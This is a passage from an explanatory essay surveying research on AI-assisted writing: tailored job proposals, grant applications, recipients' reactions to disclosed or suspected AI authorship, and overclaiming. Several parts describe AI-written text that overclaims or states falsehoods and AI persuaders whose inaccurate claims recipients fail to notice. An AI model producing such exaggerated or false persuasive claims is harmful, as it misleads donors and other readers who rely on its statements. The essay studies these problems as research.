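|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters | 25 | 26 | 100 |
| Panel's rating of a tailored letter, out of 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of an interview with a tailored letter | 40% | 38% | 10% |
| Chance of an interview with a standard letter | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Good candidates among those interviewed | 80% | 77% | 20% |

Once everyone uses AI, sending a polished letter works no better than sending a standard one. Most of the weaker candidates have a better chance than they did at the start, but only because the manager can no longer identify the good candidates, whose chance has fallen from 40% to 10%.

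Letters to politicians work similarly. Kreps and Kriner point out that the effort of writing one has traditionally shown legislators how much a constituent cares. Even without AI, people have tried to fake that effort. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, an organized campaign submitted more than eight million and a single student's script submitted seven million. Officials could spot the fakery because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, but a language model can make every comment different.

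AI writing help can make recipients' judgments better as well as worse. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in hiring and startup investing. When applicants could use ChatGPT, employers and investors became 4% to 9% less accurate at picking the right people. But their accuracy improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. Presumably, poor English had been hiding good candidates, and clearer writing let them show their ability. In the paper's model, the overall effect depends on whether AI improves experts' applications more or less than other people's.

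### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Something close to the hospice example happened on Freelancer.com, a website where people compete for short online jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. In April 2023, the company added a button that generates a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used the button, but the company records it. Researchers therefore didn't have to guess with an AI detector, but they couldn't see who used ChatGPT or another outside tool.

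Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They had an AI model score how well each proposal fitted its job, on a scale from 0 to 18. Most of the score was for tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the task, and the rest was for general qualities such as clear English. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

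| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut that helps as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score, among workers hired | 1.7 pp | None |

Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring proposals won jobs nearly four times as often as the average proposal. By 2024, the success rate was about the same at every score. Among applicants with similar prices and reputations, a high score still helped a little (third row). Proposals written with the button scored 11.88 on average, which would have put them among the strongest applications two years earlier.

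The letters' scores varied more than before, so employers were disregarding differences they could have seen. The last row suggests why this was sensible. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a better-fitting one and tended to do the job well. With the AI button, the proposals that took longer had lower scores. Time spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text.

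This is a comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. For instance, the average number of applicants per job rose from 29 to 63, which by itself would make each proposal less likely to succeed. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, come closer to isolating the effect of the button, because only workers on certain paid plans had it. They used 5.8 million proposals for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023 to compare how results changed for workers with and without access, a method called difference-in-differences.

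Using the button made proposals match the wording of the job post much more closely, by 1.31 standard deviations. The benefit to workers is less certain. Access to the button raised the chance of a callback (a message from the employer) from about 7.4% to 7.8%, but this result disappears when the researchers allow for the possibility that callback rates in the two groups may already have been trending slightly differently.

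Over the same period, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% across the market, with most of the change coming within a month. It weakened by 70% among proposals written with the button, which suggests that employers recognized some of them, but it also weakened by 36% among proposals written without the button. The 36% drop is the best evidence for the signaling argument, because workers who did their own tailoring apparently benefited less from it once others could tailor for free. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT, though, so the figure probably overstates the loss to people who wrote their own proposals.

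Employers turned to evidence harder to fake. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation on the site grew 22% stronger, which disadvantages newcomers. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the button appeared discounted tailoring more than those who had not. But Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or in what they paid.

Who gets hired can change even if the number of hires doesn't. Galdin and Silbert used a model of the pre-ChatGPT market to simulate what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because better workers tended to charge more and so lost out when price became more important. These are estimates from a model, and real proposals still give employers some information.

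Workers submitted over three-quarters of the proposals written with the button within a minute of clicking it. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, and the average chance was 0.44%. People probably edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the difference. But it is plausible that employers still noticed details that the button could not supply.

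Employers' use of AI has not obviously made up for this. Cui and colleagues cite a study of a similar market in which employers had AI help writing job posts. They posted more jobs, but the number of matches did not increase.

The résumé experiment, in which writing help did no apparent harm to employers, fits these results better than it seems to, because correcting spelling doesn't make an applicant look as if she has studied the job post. Galdin and Silbert also found that, before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay for tailoring but not detectably for general writing quality.

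### Grant proposals and scientific papers

Scientific reviewers are experts and read more carefully than someone hiring for a $100 coding job, so they might be harder to impress with good prose. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied applications to the two main US funders of basic science, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It used confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large universities, and public records of funded projects. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that the study covered 5,700 proposals and 131,000 awards.

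The researchers estimated AI use by comparing each abstract's wording with human abstracts from 2021 and with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They compared proposals by the same scientist. At NIH, a proposal with high AI involvement was about four percentage points more likely to win funding than one with low involvement. At NSF, they detected no difference.

AI may have helped NIH proposals in ways other than improving the writing. At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to work that the agency had recently funded. Funded NIH projects with more AI involvement also led to about 5% more papers, but not to detectably more highly cited ones. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculates that reviewers may prefer incremental projects that are sure to produce publications, and that AI helps proposals fit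 this pattern. If so, AI changed what the scientists appeared to be proposing as well as how they described it. But the scientists may instead have used AI more for their conventional ideas. Nobody assigned AI use at random, and comparing each scientist's proposals only with one another doesn't rule this out.

AI seems to have reversed what complex writing indicates about a scientific paper's quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar detector to 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without detected AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers, which were more complex on average. They found the same reversal for promotional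 language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research, but they say they have not established cause and effect. Scientists may rely on AI most heavily when their results are weak. The detector would also miss light editing, so the AI-assisted group probably contains few authors who used AI only to fix their English. Whatever the cause, a reader who had learned from older papers that elaborate prose indicates good work would now be misled, and a reward model trained on that reader's judgments would make the same mistake.

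### The letters around the letter

The panel in the hospice example can reasonably keep rating the tailored letter 8. The letter is as clear and specific as ever, and the manager herself might give it an 8 if she saw it on its own. The rating can't reflect the other 99 letters on her desk, because a rater who sees one text, or two drafts of it, knows nothing about the others. Hiring better raters or asking them a better question wouldn't change that.

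A field outcome does reflect what other senders do, but only at the time of the test. If the hospice had tested the AI assistant when only one applicant had it, it would have measured a gain of 38 percentage points, which would have been correct then but soon out of date. The 8% gain in the résumé experiment may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since half the newcomers and all the established workers on the site didn't have the tool. Van Inwegen and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other people.

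When Galdin and Silbert designed their scoring system, they considered training a model to recognize the proposals that had won jobs before ChatGPT. They decided against it because what won jobs then depended on how everyone else was applying. Training a writing assistant on those results would have taught it to produce the kind of tailoring that employers were about to stop rewarding.

The problem is smaller when one writer's success doesn't reduce another's chances. An agency can fund only so many projects, but a bank has no fixed number of refunds, so a complaint that is easier to follow can still help its writer even if every other complaint is just as easy to follow. However, the gain would shrink as more customers use AI if complaint handlers have been treating professional prose as a sign that a customer won't give up. We can't tell from the complaints that Shin and colleagues studied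 whether this happens, because fewer than one in ten were AI-written by the end of the data.

Lapsed donors fall between these cases, since they can support several charities but not every one that writes. If the story of a patient's last birthday brings in money this year, other charities' assistants may soon write similar stories. Even then, the coordinator's panel would have no reason to rate draft B lower, because it sees only her two drafts.

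## How recipients react when they suspect AI

The coordinator's panel also read both drafts without knowing that an AI had written them. Most donors won't know either, but some may suspect it or find out. Of four donors who receive draft B, one might never think of AI, another might wonder whether a person wrote the story of the patient's last birthday, a third might see a note at the foot of the page saying the hospice used AI, and a fourth might hear about it from a volunteer. Any of them might think less of the letter, trust the hospice less or become less willing to give. These reactions don't always occur together, and researchers have studied some combinations much more than others.

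| What the recipient knows | Rating of the text | Trust in the sender | Persuasion or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thinks of AI | As high as for human text, often higher | As high as for a human writer | About as much as with human text, or slightly more |
| Suspects AI | Less sincere | Somewhat lower | Less willing to return a kindness |
| Hears it from the sender | Lower for apologies and stories, little change for information | Lower | Little change for policy arguments, less forgiveness after apologies |
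| Hears it from someone else | Little evidence | Lowest | Little evidence |

### Recipients rarely think of AI on their own

Most recipients seem to be like the first donor. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you from a close friend, an application to be their nanny, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, but the instructions didn't mention AI. The researchers then told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that Alex had sent AI text without changing it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

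The researchers combined the ratings into a score where one point is roughly one standard deviation. Alex scored 0.43 among people who had heard nothing and 0.39 among people who believed Alex had written the email, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who knew about the AI, Alex scored −0.94.

Participants who were told that either a person or AI could have written the email gave Alex 0.13, about a fifth of the way down from the human score to the AI score. If people weight the two impressions by how likely each seems, this group saw only a 19% chance that AI had written the email. The figure was lowest for the cover letter, at 14%, although job applicants have an obvious reason to get help. But some of these participants may have thought AI quite likely and still given Alex the benefit of the doubt. They had reason to consider AI use, since 46% of all participants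 had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment, with 654 people seven months later, gave the same result. It used new messages, such as a dating profile and an apology for a canceled dinner.

It is less clear whether people know how common AI writing is. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI for a message, which is less than the share of participants who had done so in the past two weeks. But people who answer online surveys probably use AI more than the average American, so the guess may not have been too low. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports research in which people made the opposite error and heavily overestimated how much others rely on AI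 compared with themselves. Even people who believe AI writing is common may not think of it while reading a friend's email.

Reading more carefully wouldn't help most recipients detect AI text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) found that people distinguish it from human text at close to chance, but Russell and colleagues (2025) found that frequent users of AI detect it well. Yet heavy users in Zhu and Molnar's experiments formed the same good impressions as everyone else when nobody mentioned AI, as Molnar reports in The Conversation. Some of them might have recognized the AI's style if asked, but they evidently didn't think to look for it.

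Readers are more watchful in some settings. Molnar told Dolan that detecting AI is now part of the job for most university instructors. Employers on Freelancer.com apparently recognized some proposals that workers had generated with the site's AI button. A donor probably reads a hospice's letter more like a friend than like an instructor, so AI's help will mostly work as the coordinator hopes. In Röttger and colleagues' trust game, for instance, readers who hadn't heard about the AI entrusted more money to AI-assisted authors.

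### Suspicion and the messages that follow

Mentioning that AI might have written Alex's email did much less harm than saying that it had. Distrust may also depend on whether other writers seem to use AI. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch et al., 2019) reported three experiments with profiles of Airbnb hosts. Readers distrusted hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or seemed to be, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. If every host appears to use AI, no host looks worse than the others for using it. The penalty might therefore shrink as AI writing becomes normal, though recipients would also learn less from each message, just as employers learned less from tailored proposals.

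Recipients can also become suspicious of messages that gave them no reason to be. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article by Lee (2026), describes two preregistered experiments that Cao and Li published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. In the first, 546 people, mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24, played an instructor receiving a student's apology. In the second, 561 people played a teacher receiving a thank-you letter. The message came with a clear sign of AI use, an ambiguous sign or no sign. Participants found it less sincere when there was a sign, especially a clear one. The signs accounted for about 14% of the otherwise unexplained variation in sincerity ratings for the apology and 9% for the thank-you letter, which are medium or larger effects by the usual standards of social science.

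Participants who first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message that had no sign of AI, and this suspicion lowered their ratings of its sincerity. In the experiment on thanks, it ultimately made them less willing to show gratitude in return. This harm falls on writers other than the one who used AI. A donor who catches one charity using AI may doubt the next charity's letter, even if its director wrote it without AI.

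Nobody knows how long such doubts last. The video came immediately before the messages. The Americans in Zhu and Molnar's second experiment had lived with AI for seven months longer than those in the first, but were no more suspicious. A recent reminder may matter more than years of general familiarity. In that case, suspicion would rise after a scandal or news report and then mostly fade.

PsyPost's *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* describes two randomized experiments on smart replies, the ready-made answers that some messaging programs offer. Zhu and Molnar summarize this research as showing that smart replies increase positive emotional language, but that people think worse of a partner they believe is using them.

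### When the sender admits it

In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, telling people that Alex had used AI lowered their impression of Alex by 1.33 points, a much larger effect than most manipulations in this field have. One participant said they would have been "very upset and hurt" that Alex couldn't take the time to say thank you. The description was extreme because Alex hadn't changed a word of the AI's text, but Röttger and colleagues found that many real writers don't either.

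Participants in the second experiment also rated how much time and mental effort Alex had put in, and how accurately the text reflected Alex's feelings. Those who knew about the AI gave lower ratings on all three. Dolan reports that mental effort and accuracy statistically explained the whole penalty. But this is a mediation analysis, and it has the same weakness as the one in the vaping trial. Someone who simply dislikes AI may rate Alex low on everything, including effort.

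Disclosing AI use can hurt organizations too. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2025) that Zhu and Molnar describe, a fictitious company apologized for a data breach. People who read that the company had used ChatGPT found the apology less sincere and less empathetic, and they were less willing to forgive. Similarly, the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* reports that people trusted an organization more when they believed a human had written its news release about a corporate crisis. A hospice might lose more than a company in the same position, because donors presumably expect a charity to mean what it says.

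The amount of help also matters. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a survey of 1,158 American professionals. Each read about a message congratulating a team on reaching its goals, written with AI help ranging from light editing to producing most of the text from a short prompt. In a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher, people in a workplace scenario found an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, if the sender had used AI to write it. Lee reports that admitting the AI use did not repair the damage. But there was no clear penalty when the sender had used AI for a single function such as translation or correcting grammar. This matches the résumé experiment, in which correcting jobseekers' mistakes helped them without making employers less satisfied.

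Setionago reports that people generally prefer senders to be open about using AI. But Lee describes a 2026 experiment with 547 people in which participants called disclosure important yet gave lower scores to the texts that disclosed AI use. The researchers warned that this rewards people who hide their use of AI.

Experience with AI seems to reduce the penalty for using it, but not eliminate it. According to The Conversation, people who used AI at least every other day judged a sender who had used it slightly less harshly than people who rarely or never did.

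### When someone else reveals it

Hiding AI use is risky because being found out damages trust more than admitting it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Lee reports that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI at work, and least when they learned about it from someone else.

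A writer who cares only about her own standing may do better by not disclosing that she used AI. If she would lose three times as much trust by being discovered as by admitting it, silence loses her less trust on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. For an ordinary email, the chance is probably far lower, because recipients rarely suspect AI.

The hospice's risk is different because its donors can all find out together. An email to a friend has one recipient, who may or may not learn that AI wrote it. If a volunteer tells the local newspaper that a computer wrote the story of a patient's last birthday, hundreds of donors and the patient's family find out the same morning. A small chance of losing much of the mailing list at once may be worse for a charity than a small, certain loss of trust every year.

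Interviews suggest why discovery hurts. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports that the researcher Lennart Ante interviewed 45 dating app users, some of whom had used AI to write messages and some of whom had received such messages. The senders often felt that AI helped them express who they really were, especially if they were anxious or writing in a second language. But many recipients were disappointed and angry when they found out. They had shared their own feelings sincerely, and the answers that moved them had come partly from a program. Some also began to doubt their own judgment. Interviews can't show how common these reactions are, because recipients who never found out can't describe one, and those who found out and didn't care may not remember it. Dating is also unusually intimate, and few donors would feel betrayed in the same way by an AI-written reply slip.

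### Arguments hold up better than apologies

AI labels weaken a message much less when it argues for a policy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written policy messages that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

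*Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label hardly changed ratings of a short text about nutrition. But only about 42% of the people who read the labeled text reported that it had mentioned a source, so most of them probably never thought of AI. This limits what the experiment can tell us about how people feel about AI advice, but it suggests that most recipients might not read an AI disclosure at the foot of a fundraising letter.

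Other findings on informative text are mixed. Lee cites a review of 47 studies on AI in news. Ten of them isolated the effect of disclosure, and these did not consistently find a loss of trust. But Noels and colleagues cite Teigen and coauthors, who found that labeling political arguments as AI-written can reduce their persuasive impact. The early health messages by GPT-3 also lost their advantage in perceived persuasiveness once readers saw a label. Readers in 2026 may interpret an AI label differently than readers of the GPT-3 messages did, since the models have improved greatly and many more people have used them.

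Believing that the other party in a conversation is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments conducted with S. Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some thought their partner was an AI chatbot and others thought it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

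Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance. There may be other reasons. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Walsh (2025) suggests that people may find an argument more credible from an AI when they would have tuned it out from a human.

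We can't infer much about letters from either result. A donor who gets an appeal can't argue with anyone right away, and the appeal comes from the hospice no matter who or what drafted it. The AI in Tomaino's experiments communicated on its own behalf, whereas a writing assistant writes on behalf of a person whose motives the recipient can still question. The lack of a live exchange may also explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no difference.

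### Evidence of care and evidence for a claim

Authorship may matter more when a message serves as evidence of the sender's care or effort than when it makes an argument, which would reconcile these findings. An apology is valuable mainly because of what it reveals about the person apologizing, while the quality of an argument for a carbon tax depends on its reasons and not on who wrote it.

If this is right, an AI label should make a message weaker evidence of how kind its sender is, whether the message itself is kind or unkind. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. Participants imagined planning a neighborhood event with a friend called John, then read a short message from him, with or without a note saying that AI had helped write parts of it. In the main experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth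 from 1 to 7.

| Message from John | Warmth without an AI label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label lowered John's warmth rating by about a point when he apologized and by slightly less when he thanked someone. It did not lower his rating when he boasted or blamed someone. The small increases in those two cases could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that AI makes an unkind message more forgivable. But with about 35 people per group, a drop of more than about 0.4 points in either case is unlikely, which is enough to reject the idea that AI labels damage every sender equally.

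An earlier experiment with 119 people measured how strongly a message indicated that John was warm. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write as John did and how likely a cold person would be. The score was the first rating divided by the sum of the two, so ratings of 6 and 2 would give 0.75. Apologies averaged 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one, which means that, on average, people learned nothing about John's warmth from a labeled apology. Blame moved from 0.39 to 0.50, but that change was not statistically significant.

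*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than people did, but only when participants believed it was human. Lee describes nine experiments at the Hebrew University in which more than 6,000 people read sympathetic replies and found the same reply more authentic if they thought a person had written it. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. Readers may be more suspicious of warmth because few people have a reason to fake hostility. Or pleasant messages may simply sound more like AI, since Dönmez and Falenska found reassuring openings in almost all of GPT-3.5's replies.

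Khadpe and colleagues' label lowered the average rating of John's competence from 4.70 to 4.09, with no significant difference between kinds of message. Participants mostly assumed that he had struggled to find the right words or was lazy, and rarely that he didn't care. Seeming less competent may hurt a job application, where the sender's ability matters most, as much as seeming less warm would hurt an apology.

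Readers' reaction to AI in creative writing is harder to explain, because a short-story writer doesn't owe them an apology or any personal care. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people, who enjoyed creative writing less and found it less authentic if they believed AI was involved. Changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration all failed to reliably reduce the effect. Readers apparently want a person behind a story for other reasons, perhaps because they take it as a record of somebody's experience. Draft B opens with that kind of story.

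The last problem is that the experiments on apologies and those on arguments usually measured different things. The apology experiments asked mainly about the sender, whereas Gallegos and colleagues asked about the policy. Labels might therefore lower trust in the sender whatever the message contains, and experiments on arguments could miss this by asking about something else. Khadpe and colleagues cite evidence that people who believed an argument came from an AI were just as persuaded as those who thought a human had written it, even though they considered the AI less trustworthy.

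A better version of the explanation is that authorship matters to the extent that the recipient's decision depends on what they think of the sender. Someone can accept an argument for a carbon tax without trusting its author, but forgiving a friend, hiring a nanny or giving to a charity requires some trust in the person or organization asking, even when the message is full of facts. This would explain why AI-written letters in Niu, Wang and colleagues' experiment raised donations about as much as human-written ones only when recipients weren't told that AI wrote them. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation properly, which would require labeling the authorship of many kinds of message and measuring both trust and action for each.

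### What the panel doesn't know

When recipients rate a draft without being told who wrote it, the rating measures how they react when they never think of AI. Recipients usually don't think of AI, so the rating is often right. But it can't show how much each draft depends on the donor's belief that a person wrote it, which can differ between drafts. Draft A would lose something if donors knew about the AI, because it opens by thanking them, but the price of a night's nursing is the same whoever wrote the draft. Draft B relies on the birthday story and a promise, and both depend on the donor believing in the sender.

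The panel originally gave draft A 4.6 and draft B 5.2. Suppose that learning about the use of AI lowers recipients' ratings of A by 0.5 points and of B by 1.5. B then leads by 0.6 points if nobody knows, and A leads by 0.4 if everybody knows. On average, B keeps its lead until 60% of the donors have found out. So for most mailings, adding a cue about authorship wouldn't change which draft the panel prefers. It would matter a lot to a charity that always discloses its use of AI, or to one whose undisclosed use is reported in a newspaper.

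The coordinator who asked for the drafts and a contractor who compares outputs for a developer both know that an AI wrote what they are rating, but their ratings still don't capture how a recipient would react to finding out. The letter isn't thanking them, so they have no reason to feel cheated. Their ratings also come too early to reflect the doubts that a discovery would raise about the hospice's later letters, or about letters from charities that don't use AI.

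## Overclaiming and the recipients who check

Draft B says that any gift will transform a family's life, but the hospice has no evidence for that. The draft is overclaiming, which means stating more than the evidence supports, or stating it with too much confidence. A donor may discover that the promise was empty even if they never learn that AI wrote the draft.

Raters may reward overclaiming, along with a confident tone and a large number of claims, both of which can be honest. Overclaims include exaggerations, which stretch something true, and falsehoods, which contradict the facts. Suppose that the invented hospice hopes to keep its night service open this winter, and that it put nine families on a waiting list last winter.

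| Feature | What the letter says | What a donor who checked would find |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | "The night service will definitely stay open this winter." | Nothing yet, but the sentence will look bad if the service closes |
| Many claims | Fifteen figures about nurses, visits and costs | Probably correct, with more chances of a mistake |
| Exaggeration | "Any gift will transform a family's life." | A typical gift pays for an hour or so of nursing |
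| Falsehood | "We have never made a family wait." | Nine families waited last winter |

A contractor who compares drafts for an AI developer sees only the middle column. The coordinator knows about the waiting list, so she would probably delete the falsehood. She is less likely to object to the exaggeration, since it makes her work look better and might bring in money.

### Confidence before and after a mistake

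People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely stocks were to rise. One gave moderate estimates that fitted the results reasonably well, and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students believed they had seen.

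This advantage can reverse once recipients catch a confident source in a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had people judge witnesses to a car accident. As the British Psychological Society describes one experiment, participants at first believed a confident witness more than an unconfident one. They believed the unconfident witness more after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident.

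From later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is informative until they get evidence about a source's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated adviser claims to be 80% sure, the adviser is right about 80% of the time. On this account, people forgive a source's mistake if the source had good reason to believe the claim or had expressed some doubt.

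Most recipients of a letter never get such evidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much this matters. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, they saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% confident and others about 30%, and each adviser was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all five. Participants learned the true weight every time. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to the confident advisers who had been wrong.

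In the second study, where this information was unavailable or had to be bought, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the record that could have shown the confidence was unjustified. A donor is in much the same position, because finding out what a gift achieved takes effort and a confident letter makes that effort seem unnecessary.

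But sounding confident is different from claiming to be certain. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) compared plain statements with statements marked as certain, in nine studies with 2,784 people. In one study, a man in a pub said that a town was 50 miles' drive away, and another man said he was certain that a different town was 50 miles' drive away. The man who hadn't mentioned certainty seemed more confident to 58% of people. Across the studies, people often found claims of certainty less trustworthy than plain ones. Teigen and Juanchich point out that nobody says "I am certain it is raining" unless somebody might disagree. The hospice would probably do better to state the price of a night's nursing than to assure donors that the price is definitely right.

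Recipients also differ in how they respond to confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. So a tone that pleases one donor may put off another.

### Strong words, strong evidence and objections

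Strong wording seems to do little for persuasion on average. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalyzed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a writer might face. The correlation with persuasiveness was .018 for using intense rather than milder language and .225 for giving more evidence rather than less. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these would be gains of about one point and about 11 or 12 points.

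They also calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study should fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, this range included both gains and losses, so the option that was better on average could easily be worse in the next letter. The interval for using more evidence, one of the two exceptions, was .04 to .40. The interval for intense language was −.20 to .23. This research therefore gives a rater good reason to prefer the draft with more evidence, but little reason to prefer the more forceful one.

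A cautious writer might worry that mentioning objections would weaken her case. Researchers call a message one-sided if it leaves them out and two-sided if it includes them. Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, found that two-sided messages did better than one-sided ones if they refuted the objections, and worse if they only mentioned them. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, reports the same pattern from a larger set of studies:

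- Refuting objections had an advantage of .08 over ignoring them, across 42 studies.
- Mentioning them without an answer had a disadvantage of .05, across 65 studies.

On the same 100-point scale, these are a gain of about four points and a loss of two or three. O'Keefe and Hoeken report an average effect of almost exactly zero across all 107 studies of two-sided messages, which would wrongly suggest that objections don't matter. Suppose some lapsed donors think that charities waste money on offices. A letter that admits the hospice has an office would probably do slightly worse than one that doesn't mention it, while a letter that adds that the office costs eight cents of each dollar would probably do slightly better. But individual results vary widely around such averages, and answering an objection that a donor had never thought of could well backfire.

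O'Keefe describes many experiments in which researchers increased people's scrutiny of a message, for instance by making the subject more relevant to them. Strong arguments generally persuaded better than weak ones, and the gap widened under scrutiny. So, as he notes, a persuader with weak arguments has a reason to avoid close attention. He argues only that several basic forms of honest conduct, such as stating one's conclusion and naming one's sources, don't seem to make a persuader less effective, not that honesty always helps.

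Almost none of this research separates good evidence from evidence that merely looks good. Including more evidence might therefore help both a writer who has five facts and one who has two and makes up three.

### More claims, true or not

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used software to extract the factual claims their persuaders made in each conversation and search the web to verify them. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 89% for the total number of claims.

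If claims persuaded people because they were true, the count of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the count of all claims. The gap between 89% and 75% is not strong evidence by itself, because groups that make more claims usually make more accurate ones, and 13 averages are too few to separate the two counts well. But accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion, and inaccurate claims were just as strongly associated with recipients' feeling that they had learned a lot.

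After each conversation, recipients said whether their partner had "lied or made things up." The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was .05, so inaccuracy explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in their answers. Recipients in these conversations mostly failed to notice false claims, so we can't assume that they automatically punish them.

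Recipients had little reason to notice false claims, because believing something false about a UK policy had no consequences for them. They may also have had little time to think of counterarguments, since slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its advantage over debaters. The result applies to recipients who don't check, and one who later looked up a figure might feel quite differently. The count would also tend to miss an exaggeration like draft B's, because a web search can't establish whether a life was transformed.

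The more claims a message makes, the more likely it is that someone who checks them will find an error. If one claim in 20 were wrong and the errors were independent, a conversation with 12 claims (the restricted AI's average) would have a 46% chance of containing at least one error. With the unrestricted AI's 37 claims, the chance would be 85%. Accuracy also varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human groups and others far less accurate. Training a model to persuade can also make it less accurate.

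### A quiz with an unreliable partner

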